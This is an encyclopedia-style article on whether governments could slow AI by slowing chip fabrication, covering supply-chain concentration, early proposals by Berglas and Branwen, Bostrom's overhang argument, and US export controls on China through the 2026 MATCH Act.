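# State-sponsored slowdown of semiconductor fabrication as a cause of delayed AI hardware progress

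## What would it mean for a government to slow chip fabrication?

A state-sponsored slowdown of semiconductor fabrication is a fall in the output of computer chips, or in the rate at which they improve, that results from a government's act. This excludes falls with other causes, such as an earthquake or a slump in demand. A slowdown matters for artificial intelligence because companies train and run AI models on specialised processors, called AI chips, and nearly all of these come from a handful of factories, or fabs, most of them in Taiwan. A government that slowed the right fabs would slow the growth of compute, the computing power available for AI, and might delay AI itself. It could do this deliberately or as an unintended effect of a war or trade dispute.

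The fall in output is relative to what the fabs would otherwise have made. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing power of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a government halved a year's output relative to that trend, the world would still add about a quarter more compute than the year before, so even a severe slowdown might look like ordinary growth from outside.

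### Fewer chips, or chips that stop improving

Compute grows when fabs make more chips and when each chip does more work. Data from a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* can be used to separate these effects for the TPU, Google's own AI chip, which Broadcom helps develop and ships. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined compute doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, Nvidia's 2022 AI chip. The average TPU therefore improved by about a fifth, from roughly 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. Better chips alone would have raised compute by about a fifth, compared with 65% from the additional shipments alone. These figures cover one product during a change of models, and the split will differ elsewhere.

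When a fab stops production, the lost output shows up within months and stops accumulating once the fab is running again. Lost improvement is harder to see, because a fab that cannot buy the next generation of machines keeps making as many chips as before and only later falls behind its rivals, by one generation and then another. Its country can partly compensate by making more of the older chips and paying for the extra electricity they use. A freeze on fab processes would slow improvement without ending it, since chips also get better through better design, faster memory and better packaging.

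A government's motive for slowing chip fabrication affects which chips become scarce and for how long. A government that wants to delay AI can restrict a production step that almost only AI chips use, and can keep the restriction in place for as long as it works. A war that stops fabrication also cuts off chips for phones and cars, and every government harmed by the loss will try to restart production. A government may also want to delay AI only in a rival country. The United States, for example, restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China to hold back Chinese AI, while American AI development continues.

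### One chip, from design to server

An AI chip begins as a design, on which engineers typically spend two to three years. They work with specialised software, and three companies hold 74% of the market for it, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of concentration along the AI supply chain. Akimitsu scores each step on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the measure that competition authorities use:

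HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one supplier's share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. Design software scores 2,030, or about five equal firms, which makes it the loosest of the chipmaking steps that Akimitsu scores.

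Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, though its share depends on what one counts. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of all AI compute to Nvidia chips, Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts the company's share of the AI chip market at about 70%, and Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, another name for AI chips. These differences hardly matter for a slowdown of fabrication, because Nvidia owns no fabs and its challengers depend on the same manufacturer. Tom's Hardware notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, also makes the chips that all five hyperscalers, the giant operators of data centres, design for themselves.

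Fabrication starts with a wafer, a disc of pure silicon 12 inches across. The fab builds circuits on it layer by layer, printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography). A wafer usually spends three months or more in the fab. Workers later cut it into pieces called dies, and a wafer of large AI chips yields dozens of usable ones. Manufacturers label their process generations in nanometres, though these labels are now more brand names than measurements. Current AI chips come from the 5- and 3-nanometre generations, and 2-nanometre production has just begun.

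TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's wafers at 5 nanometres and below, with a plausible range of 85% to 95%, according to the methodology of Epoch AI's dataset on chip components. Its lead looks smaller across the whole foundry business (making chips to other companies' designs), which includes older processes used for cars and appliances. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for China's SMIC. A government's reach depends on where the fabs are, and the data on location are weaker. Akimitsu puts 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication (processors made with the most advanced processes in volume production) in Taiwan, but that figure comes from 2021 research, before TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona.

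High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only three companies make it in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year earlier, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. On those shares, the concentration index fell from about 4,760 to about 3,910 in a year. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. These changes don't make the supply much safer from governments, because both companies are South Korean and together they hold over 80% of the market.

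Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working AI chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base, and virtually all high-end AI chips use it. TSMC holds about 90% of this step, which gives a concentration index of 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 equal-sized firms. A failed attempt can ruin both the finished processor and the expensive memory. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later.

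Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the chips in servers and racks with networking, power supply and cooling, which usually adds a few weeks. A few companies own most of the machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

These stages overlap, and their timing determines how soon anyone would notice a stoppage. In Epoch AI's model, a finished wafer waits one to four weeks for testing and cutting, then spends about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final tests. The model therefore assumes about ten weeks between finished wafer and sold chip, with a range of eight to fourteen. An earlier Epoch AI analysis puts the making of the processor roughly sixteen weeks before shipment. Including the months in the fab, it takes roughly half a year to get from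 blank silicon to sale. If a fab stopped today while packaging continued, chip sales would not fall for about ten weeks.

Stocks of chips would extend that further. In January 2026, Nvidia held inventory that had cost $21.4 billion to manufacture, including $8.8 billion of finished products and the same amount of part-finished ones. Not all of it was a reserve for Nvidia's usual customers. According to Epoch AI, Reuters had reported that about 700,000 H200 chips were in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers once exports were approved.

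### Why there are so few fabs

A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build. The most likely source of that money is sales of the previous generation of chips, which gives an advantage to the companies that already sell the most. By TrendForce's figures, TSMC took in nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung's foundry business took in $3.26 billion. Samsung can draw on its memory profits to keep up, but smaller companies cannot, and some have stopped trying. GlobalFoundries, now the fifth-largest foundry, gave up developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018 and has stayed with older ones since.

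Money alone would not be enough, because the equipment supply also has bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, so that step scores the full 10,000 on the index. According to Akimitsu's compilation, five firms account for 70% of wafer-fabrication equipment, and five for 90% of silicon wafers. Each of these is nearly a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that losing one stops production downstream.

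Experience may be the scarcest input to chip fabrication. A chip goes through many hundreds of operations, and a slight fault in one of them can ruin it. Engineers raise the yield, the share of dies that work, by running large volumes through the line and tracing what went wrong, so the firm with the most customers also learns the fastest. Firms do compete to make the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. But those were a laptop processor and a phone processor. An AI chip is much larger, and at a given rate of defects a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

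### Where a cut would fall hardest

AI chips use very different shares of the world's supply of their three scarce components. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the remaining wafers went into phones, laptops and ordinary servers. A government that cut the packaging supply by a tenth would therefore cut AI chip production by about a tenth, because almost no one else uses the packaging. Cutting the supply of advanced wafers by a tenth need not reduce AI chip production at all, provided TSMC gave AI customers priority and reduced its supply to phone makers instead.

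That cushion has probably shrunk since. TrendForce describes TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines as fully booked in the second quarter of 2026 because of demand for AI processors, and TechInsights also reports a shortage of leading-edge capacity. TSMC could still make AI chips in place of phone chips on a full line, but only by displacing customers who have contracts. Reprioritising orders would not help if all of TSMC's production in Taiwan stopped.

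For raw materials, a shortage is much more dangerous than a price rise, and Akimitsu gives a simple argument for this. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Suppose gallium, a metal used in some kinds of chip, accounted for a thousandth of a chip's cost. A tenfold increase in its price would then raise the chip's cost by less than 1%, and buyers of AI chips would hardly notice. But a fab without gallium cannot make a chip that needs it, at any price. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned them to the United States in 2024.

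Akimitsu points out that competition law can do little about such dependence, because the tightest bottlenecks in production are in foreign jurisdictions or under state control. Governments can slow one another's fabs, or their own, in six main ways.

| Route | Who acts | Whose fabs slow down | Is delaying AI the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on a rival | States that supply chipmaking equipment and software | The rival's | Yes, but only the rival's AI |
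| Embargo of inputs | A state that controls a material or an energy supply | Any that depend on the import | Rarely; the usual aim is leverage in a dispute |
| Rationing at home | The government of the country where the fabs stand | Its own | Rarely; it needs the power, materials or chips for something else |
| War over Taiwan | China, by blockade or invasion | Taiwan's, and others that rely on Taiwanese suppliers | Probably not; the loss is a side effect |
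| Deliberate destruction | An attacker, or a defender denying the fabs to an attacker | An enemy's, an ally's or its own | Possibly; denying chips to an enemy is the more familiar motive |
| International agreement | Several governments together | Their own | Yes |

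## Where did the idea of delaying AI by slowing chip factories come from?

The idea is older than today's AI chips. Anthony Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, proposed a moratorium on faster computers, with governments outlawing the manufacture of the chips. Berglas feared that a computer about as good at programming as people would repeatedly improve its own program and eventually have no use for humans.

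Berglas aimed at hardware because he thought nobody could control the software. The human genome fits on an audio CD, and by his rough arithmetic the part that separates human intelligence from a chimpanzee's comes to about 0.01 megabytes. A few insights might therefore be enough to create AI, and a small team of programmers anywhere could have them. But powerful chips need large investments, many kinds of specialist and very precise machinery. His precedent was nuclear fuel, which governments control because it is hard to make and because anyone with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can build an atomic bomb relatively easily.

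Berglas's own estimates count against the plan. He reckoned that understanding speech takes up well over 0.01% of the brain, and ordinary desktops could already do it almost as well as people. A machine 10,000 times as powerful as a desktop should then match a whole brain, and someone could assemble one from existing processors. Berglas therefore wrote that governments should ideally make new processors weaker and destroy the old ones. He thought a machine with the power of a 1990 desktop would still run nearly all useful software. These measures might delay AI by a few decades or centuries. According to a note in Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Berglas no longer believes that anyone can effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent human-level AI.

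### From the chip to the factory

Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, wrote the essay before coming across Berglas's proposal, and concentrated on the factory. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though Branwen uses the term loosely for the falling price of computing. The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. The pace of hardware progress affects which kinds of AI appear, and when.
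2. A few very large fabs make the most advanced chips.
3. Those fabs are fragile, though small groups such as terrorists could not exploit this.
4. States can therefore steer hardware progress by acting on the fabs.

Branwen was most concerned about whole brain emulation, a running software copy of a person's brain. Estimates of the computing power it would need ranged from 10¹⁸ operations a second for a coarse model to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules. The fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure around 2019 and the higher one around 2111. AI written from scratch would depend more on good algorithms and might need far less hardware, so slower hardware progress would make emulation less likely to come first. Many people who had thought about emulations considered them untrustworthy and dangerous. The essay is about whether a government could cause a slowdown. Branwen declined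 to argue that one was desirable, and pointed out that slower economic growth causes deaths.

The chip industry was already consolidating in 2012. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometres. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and estimates for TSMC's latest exceeded $9 billion. Restrictions might push production into many small fabs, which governments would find harder to control. Branwen argued that this shift would itself slow progress, because costs fall with accumulated volume, so small fabs would make worse and more expensive chips.

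A large fab would also be hard to hide. A leading-edge fab is a vast, specially constructed building that uses a great deal of water and power, whereas illegal drugs come from small, low-tech laboratories and counterfeit electronics from legitimate factories running unreported shifts. The industry has since become even more concentrated, and TSMC now dominates the leading edge.

### Why only states could do it, and why they might refuse

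Branwen had four reasons for ruling out small groups. Guarding a fab against them costs little compared with building one. Terrorist groups are badly organised and rarely achieve their goals, and the people most willing to use violence over a speculative danger tend to be those who overestimate it most. Such a group might reach facilities in one country and its neighbours, but the industry would recover elsewhere within years. Its members would also gain nothing from success except the absence of faster chips. States, by contrast, have armed forces, effective ways of making decisions, influence abroad and an interest in preserving the status quo. As far as Branwen could tell, every leading-edge fab in 2012 was in the United States or an allied country.

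Branwen used nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can hold back a technology. In 1960 John F. Kennedy thought that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1964. *Slowing Moore's Law* counts only eight nuclear powers in 2012, and lists several other countries that gave up their weapons or programmes. The newer powers' bombs were crude compared with American and Russian ones. Branwen concluded that governments can suppress the most advanced form of a technology more easily than its older forms.

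I think most of this comparison fits a different policy.

Nuclear non-proliferation held back newcomers but not the leading countries. The United States went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in seven years. Non-proliferation is therefore a better precedent for export controls, which keep a rival behind, than for a worldwide slowdown, which would have to restrain the leaders. Chips are also harder to give up than bombs because every part of an economy uses them. An early reader of the essay doubted that any government would accept such a handicap to its economy and defence.

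Branwen also expected restraint because of nuclear history. In the late 1940s the United States was the only nuclear power and expected the Soviet Union to take another five to ten years to build a bomb. The American government rejected proposals for a preventive strike or an ultimatum. Branwen thought the case for acting had been much clearer then than any case for stopping AI, and so predicted with "~100% confidence" that no state would ever launch a conventional attack on fabs to delay AI. One government's decision cannot support that much certainty, and the inference depends on fear of AI staying weaker than fear of a Soviet bomb was. The prediction also does not cover a war fought for other reasons that stops fabs, or legal and economic pressure.

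### Does the industry make up lost output?

A stoppage would hardly matter to AI if chip factories soon caught up. Branwen's main evidence that they might not catch up quickly comes from hard drives. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a manufacturing hub that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Western Digital restarted one plant that December and others in March 2012, and the industry's shipments recovered by September 2012.

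Prices took longer to recover. Branwen had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011 and assumed that the price of storage halves every 12 months, a version of Kryder's law, so a 3-terabyte drive should have cost about $50 a year later. The cheapest one cost $200, four times as much. Because that gap equals two halvings, Branwen concluded that the floods had set progress back by two years.

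An early reader objected that a price rise during a shortage is not evidence about the cost of manufacturing. Research had continued, the reader argued, so prices should return to trend once the plants reopened. Branwen did not expect prices to catch up. In August 2012, when 3 terabytes of storage cost $150, Branwen forecast only that prices would resume halving every year from that level. Prices fell more slowly than that, and all four forecasts failed.

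| Date | Branwen's forecast (gigabytes per dollar) | Outcome | Forecast with a slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 22 | 24 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23 | 27 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 30 | 32 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 | 36 |

The last column uses the experience of Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk. Its cost per gigabyte fell by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, before the floods, which means that it halved about every 2.3 years. Starting from the 20 gigabytes that a dollar bought in August 2012, the same pace gives

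gigabytes per dollar after t years = 20 × (1/0.55)^(t/2)

or 36 after two years, close to the actual 33. Backblaze's bulk prices are not the retail prices that Branwen tracked, but the match suggests that most of the error came from assuming too fast a trend. The floods still left a mark. In March 2014 a dollar bought about 30 gigabytes, roughly what it had bought Branwen three years earlier. Backblaze's costs took two years to return to their level before the floods, when industry commentators had expected three months to a year.

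The floods poorly explain a later slowdown, when Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. Mergers had reduced the industry from scores of manufacturers to three, which weakened the pressure to cut prices, and the two leaders, Seagate and Western Digital, were absorbing large acquisitions. Buyers were moving from desktops and laptops to tablets. New 6- and 8-terabyte drives were no cheaper per gigabyte than 4-terabyte ones, which may mean that the technology was reaching diminishing returns. The research firm iSuppli also blamed long-term contracts for the slow recovery in prices. Branwen replied that every industry has such peculiarities and that outsiders discover them only after a disruption. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a quick recovery, but mergers and technical limits could have slowed the fall in hard drive prices without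 any flood.

The Sumitomo case is weaker evidence. In July 1993 a fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin for packaging memory chips; contemporary and later estimates of the share range from 60% to over 90%. Within weeks the average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte, while large buyers with contracts paid about 50% more than in May. Panic buying explains this first jump better than lost production does. Jim Handy, a memory-chip analyst whom Branwen quotes, wrote that the industry found plentiful substitutes within a week. A shortage was already developing before the fire. It lasted until the end of 1995, longer than any before it, but Handy attributed its length to other causes. Branwen noticed that memory prices stopped falling from about 1993 to 1997, but conceded that it is hard to judge how much the fire contributed.

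Toshiba's stoppages happened at the fabs themselves. In December 2010 a power interruption of less than a tenth of a second halted a plant making flash memory, which stores data in phones, and the plant took two days to return to full operation. *Slowing Moore's Law* puts the loss at 20% of the plant's output for the quarter and 7.5% of the world's. Both figures were forecasts. Toshiba had warned that shipments might fall by as much as 20% over about two months, which one analyst called a worst case. The iSuppli analyst behind the 7.5% figure expected no effect on the year as a whole, while one at Barclays Capital expected a loss of 3% to 5% of the 2011 supply. Since iSuppli had predicted 70% growth in shipments that year, even the Barclays figure amounts to only three to five weeks of growth. In June 2019 a 13-minute outage at a fab that Toshiba shared with Western Digital cut the world's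 flash output for the quarter by an estimated 16%, or about 4% of a year's output.

Short stoppages like these set production back by weeks, and after a long one, hard-drive prices took two or three years to return to their old level. There is less slack in AI chip production than in either case, because a fab running at full capacity, as TSMC's advanced lines were in mid-2026, cannot speed up afterwards to replace the wafers it lost.

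### Bostrom's case for slower hardware

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether slower hardware progress would be good, a question Branwen had set aside. According to *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a reading-group guide on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom argued that faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which he thought was probably bad. He also argued that it lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built, and that it tends to increase the hardware overhang, the surplus of computing power already available when someone first writes the software for human-level AI.

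Suppose AI software needs 1,000 chips to run. Its owners can soon run 1,000 copies if a million chips are available, or 100,000 copies if 100 million are. A larger overhang therefore gives people less time to respond, makes it harder to limit the hardware an AI can access, and helps small projects compete, including careless ones. Bostrom thought a faster transition might have one benefit, preventing conflict, because it makes it more likely that a single body ends up able to make decisions for the whole world. He still judged faster hardware to be bad on balance from an impersonal perspective, which gives full weight to people not yet born. People alive today have more reason to want speed, since many will die before a delayed superintelligence could help them.

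Bostrom's case also depends on waiting being fairly safe. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, questioned this with an argument about the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no alien civilisations, so some step between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, AI is probably not what makes it hard, because an AI that seized power and spread through space would be as visible as its makers would have been. Other dangers that arrive before AI would then be worse than Bostrom supposed, and slower hardware would expose humanity to them for longer. Commenters replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising anything, and that the known dangers look too weak to stop nearly every civilisation, which suggests that the hard step is already past. The argument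 is very weak evidence for or against slowing chip production.

Bostrom thought existing hardware was already good enough for many of the ways computers help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei's other, more practical objection is that people in the 1800s could have thought the same about their machines, and they would have missed most of what came later.

The overhang argument is dated because it assumes that hardware accumulates while programmers search for a missing insight, whereas today's developers train models on as many chips as they can get. Some overhang remains, because the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. A temporary slowdown could even create a new overhang. Researchers would keep improving algorithms during the shortage, and if the fabs then recovered quickly, there would suddenly be many more chips to run the better software.

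Better software can also make up for missing hardware. The guide illustrates this with curves for Go, which show a fast computer with a weak algorithm playing as well as a slower computer with a good one. A chip shortage would give developers more reason to look for better algorithms, so AI would probably be delayed less than hardware.

### What has changed since 2012

Branwen's original reason for interest in the fabs no longer applies, because companies built powerful AI before anyone emulated a brain. They did so by training neural networks, which takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, so the route that Branwen expected to rely mainly on algorithms turned out to rely heavily on fabs as well.

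The industry is also richer than Branwen expected. TSMC's revenue in 2010 was $14 billion, while the fab it planned to start in 2015 was projected to cost more than $26 billion, and Branwen doubted that a chipmaker could survive losing one or two fabs. In some economic models, rising fab costs slowed Moore's law sometime between 2015 and 2025. TSMC now takes in about $40 billion a quarter, roughly twice the minimum cost of a leading-edge fab. When an early reader argued that customers would pay several times more for chips if they had to, Branwen replied that chipmakers could not charge much above $1,000 for a processor. Buyers now pay tens of thousands of dollars for a single AI chip. A company that lost a fab today could probably find the money to replace it, but construction and training engineers would still take time.

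Branwen expected China to be the last obstacle to arise. The chief designer of the Loongson, a Chinese processor, had projected parity with Intel in about 2031, and Branwen supposed that by the 2040s, when emulation might become feasible, all the fabs that mattered could be in China. Branwen thought China was unlikely to join a plan to slow them because its government depends on economic growth, its large companies could defend their interests, and the government regards international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it. On Branwen's timetable, other governments had about twenty years before China's cooperation mattered. But AI arrived sooner, and China's SMIC already earns nearly as much foundry revenue as Samsung. Anyone who proposes a treaty on AI chips now needs China's support from the start. Meanwhile, the United States has chosen to slow China's fabs without its consent.

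## How have export controls slowed chip fabrication in China?

An export control can stop a factory within months if the factory still depends on foreign suppliers for nearly everything. The clearest case is Fujian Jinhua, which makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Local authorities in Fujian province founded it in February 2016, and in May it contracted with the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop a manufacturing process. According to AnandTech's *U.S. Government Indicts Chinese DRAM Maker JHICC on Industrial Espionage*, Jinhua began building a $5.65 billion fab in July, well before it had a process to run there. Micron accused UMC of hiring away Micron engineers in Taiwan to obtain the technology.

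By October 2018 Jinhua's fab was within months of full production of about 60,000 wafers a month. The US Commerce Department then added the company to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods or technology without a licence. The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) gave the largely economic reason that the new output, which probably relied on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of the American companies that supply memory for military systems.

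After the US ban, Jinhua first lost its equipment suppliers. It bought mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*, and a chip analyst told Reuters that building a leading-edge fab without these American companies was "pretty much impossible". The companies' staff left within weeks, and Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes European suppliers leaving too. UMC then dissolved the team of about 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua, and more than 200 returned to Taiwan, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. Jinhua was also running out of imported materials. The Financial Times reported that production would halt by March 2019, about five months after the ban.

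Jinhua was easy to stop because it had never made chips in volume. SMIC, which the US added to the Entity List in December 2020, already had working fabs and trained engineers, and it kept producing chips. The ban did not stop Jinhua permanently either. A US judge acquitted the company of the related criminal charges in 2024, and Epoch AI counts it among the Chinese companies likely to have meaningful capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2030.

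### What each control blocks

The United States has since extended this approach from one company to most of China's advanced chip industry, with help from the Netherlands and Japan.

| Control | Start | Production step it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal to license EUV machines for China | 2019 | Printing the finest patterns |
| US rules on advanced chipmaking | October 2022 | Depositing, etching and inspecting layers, in fabs that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres and below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more |
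| Japanese licensing of 23 types of equipment | July 2023 | Cleaning, coating, etching and printing wafers |
| Dutch licensing of advanced immersion machines | September 2023 | Printing fine patterns without EUV |
| US rules on HBM and further tools | December 2024 | Supplying AI chips with memory, and making that memory in China |
| End of standing US waivers for foreign-owned fabs | 31 December 2025 | Expanding or upgrading the Chinese fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC |
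| MATCH Act | Proposed | Buying the remaining immersion machines, and maintaining installed ones |

The October 2022 rules restrict some equipment sales according to what the Chinese fab makes. An American company may sell an etching tool to a fab that makes chips for washing machines, but needs a licence to sell it to one that makes 14-nanometre processors. The rules also stop American citizens from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, so China loses engineers as well as equipment, as Jinhua did. The rules are hard to enforce because officials have to know what each fab makes, and a company can buy tools for a permitted fab and use them to help a restricted one.

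The Dutch and Japanese rules matter most for lithography, because no American company makes the machines that print advanced chips. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. Chinese fabs instead use immersion lithography, which shines deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. A single exposure cannot print the finest lines, so engineers split the pattern across several, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and increases the chance of misalignment.

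SMIC has taken multipatterning further than the 2022 rules were meant to allow. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. But the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030.

The December 2024 rules targeted AI chips more directly by banning sales of HBM to China. Chinese companies expected the ban and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips, and expects it to run out in 2026. The advance purchases therefore postponed much of the rules' effect by more than a year.

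Foreign-owned fabs in China had been an exception to the controls, because Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had standing permission to bring in American equipment. In August and September 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this permission. It then issued licences for 2026 that must be renewed each year. The department says it will license what the existing fabs need to operate, but not what they would need to expand or upgrade. These fabs mostly make ordinary memory and older processors, so the change has little effect on AI chips for now, but the US government could now stop some very large fabs by refusing to renew their licences.

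### The MATCH Act and the machines already in place

Chipmaking machines already installed in China keep running under a ban on new sales, as long as someone supplies spare parts and keeps them calibrated. A ban on servicing them would gradually reduce China's chip output.

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) is meant to do both. American agencies would press allied governments to stop selling key equipment anywhere in China, so no one would need to know what each fab makes. Allies would also have to refuse licences for exports to listed facilities and for servicing equipment there. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is sponsoring the bill, lists Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and the flash-memory maker YMTC among the targets, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* adds CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and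 Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the countrywide ban would cover at least immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etchers, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures.

Allies would have 150 days to comply. After that, the United States would claim authority over any machine containing American technology, wherever it was built. The Next Web expects a servicing ban to affect every advanced and near-advanced fab in China.

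U.S. allies resent being told what their companies may sell. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *Roundup* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden then backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Germany has its own stake because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

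On 8 December 2026 a softer version of the bill appeared in the text of the annual US defence bill, which the House had yet to pass. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said this version would still bar American technology from several advanced tools that companies can now export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). If this version passes, the controls will also be harder to reverse because, as ChinaTalk points out, no future president could lift them alone.

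### How much AI compute does China make?

Most estimates focus on Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips and has the largest market share of any Chinese AI chip designer. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire multiplied the published performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. Huawei's production was uncertain, so McGuire used a central case near the top of public estimates and a high case twice as large. Epoch AI later estimated production from memory supply by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support.

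| Estimate | Year | Huawei's AI chips | Nvidia's AI chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central case | 2025 | 400,000 | 4.5 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 5% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |

The number of chips has been harder to estimate than the share of compute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000, which was McGuire's high case. Counting Huawei's Ascend chips also overstates what Chinese fabs can do, because many of those chips contain foreign parts. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules, and a teardown of the 910C,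 Huawei's leading 2025 chip, found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, 26 times as much. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has nearly seven times the computing power. Huawei's share is at most 6% within the estimate's uncertainty range. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate of Huawei's share from the Institute for Progress. That estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States.

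These comparisons use peak arithmetic speed, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Huawei tries to compensate by wiring far more chips together. One current system has 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

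### Memory is the bottleneck now, and lithography comes next

Huawei is short of HBM. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's figure, only 240,000, or 16%, have HBM from Chinese makers. Half of the total, 750,000, use a slower memory related to the kind in phones. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM, either from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 more use newly smuggled HBM.

Foreign memory supports a larger share of Huawei's compute than of its chip count. The new 950-series chips each have about half the computing power of an H100, so 1.07 million of them supply about 535,000 H100-equivalents. The older 910Cs must supply the remaining 345,000 or so. Counting both the 910Cs and the 950s with smuggled memory, foreign HBM supports roughly 44% of Huawei's compute in 2026. Huawei will have to replace most of that once the stockpile is gone.

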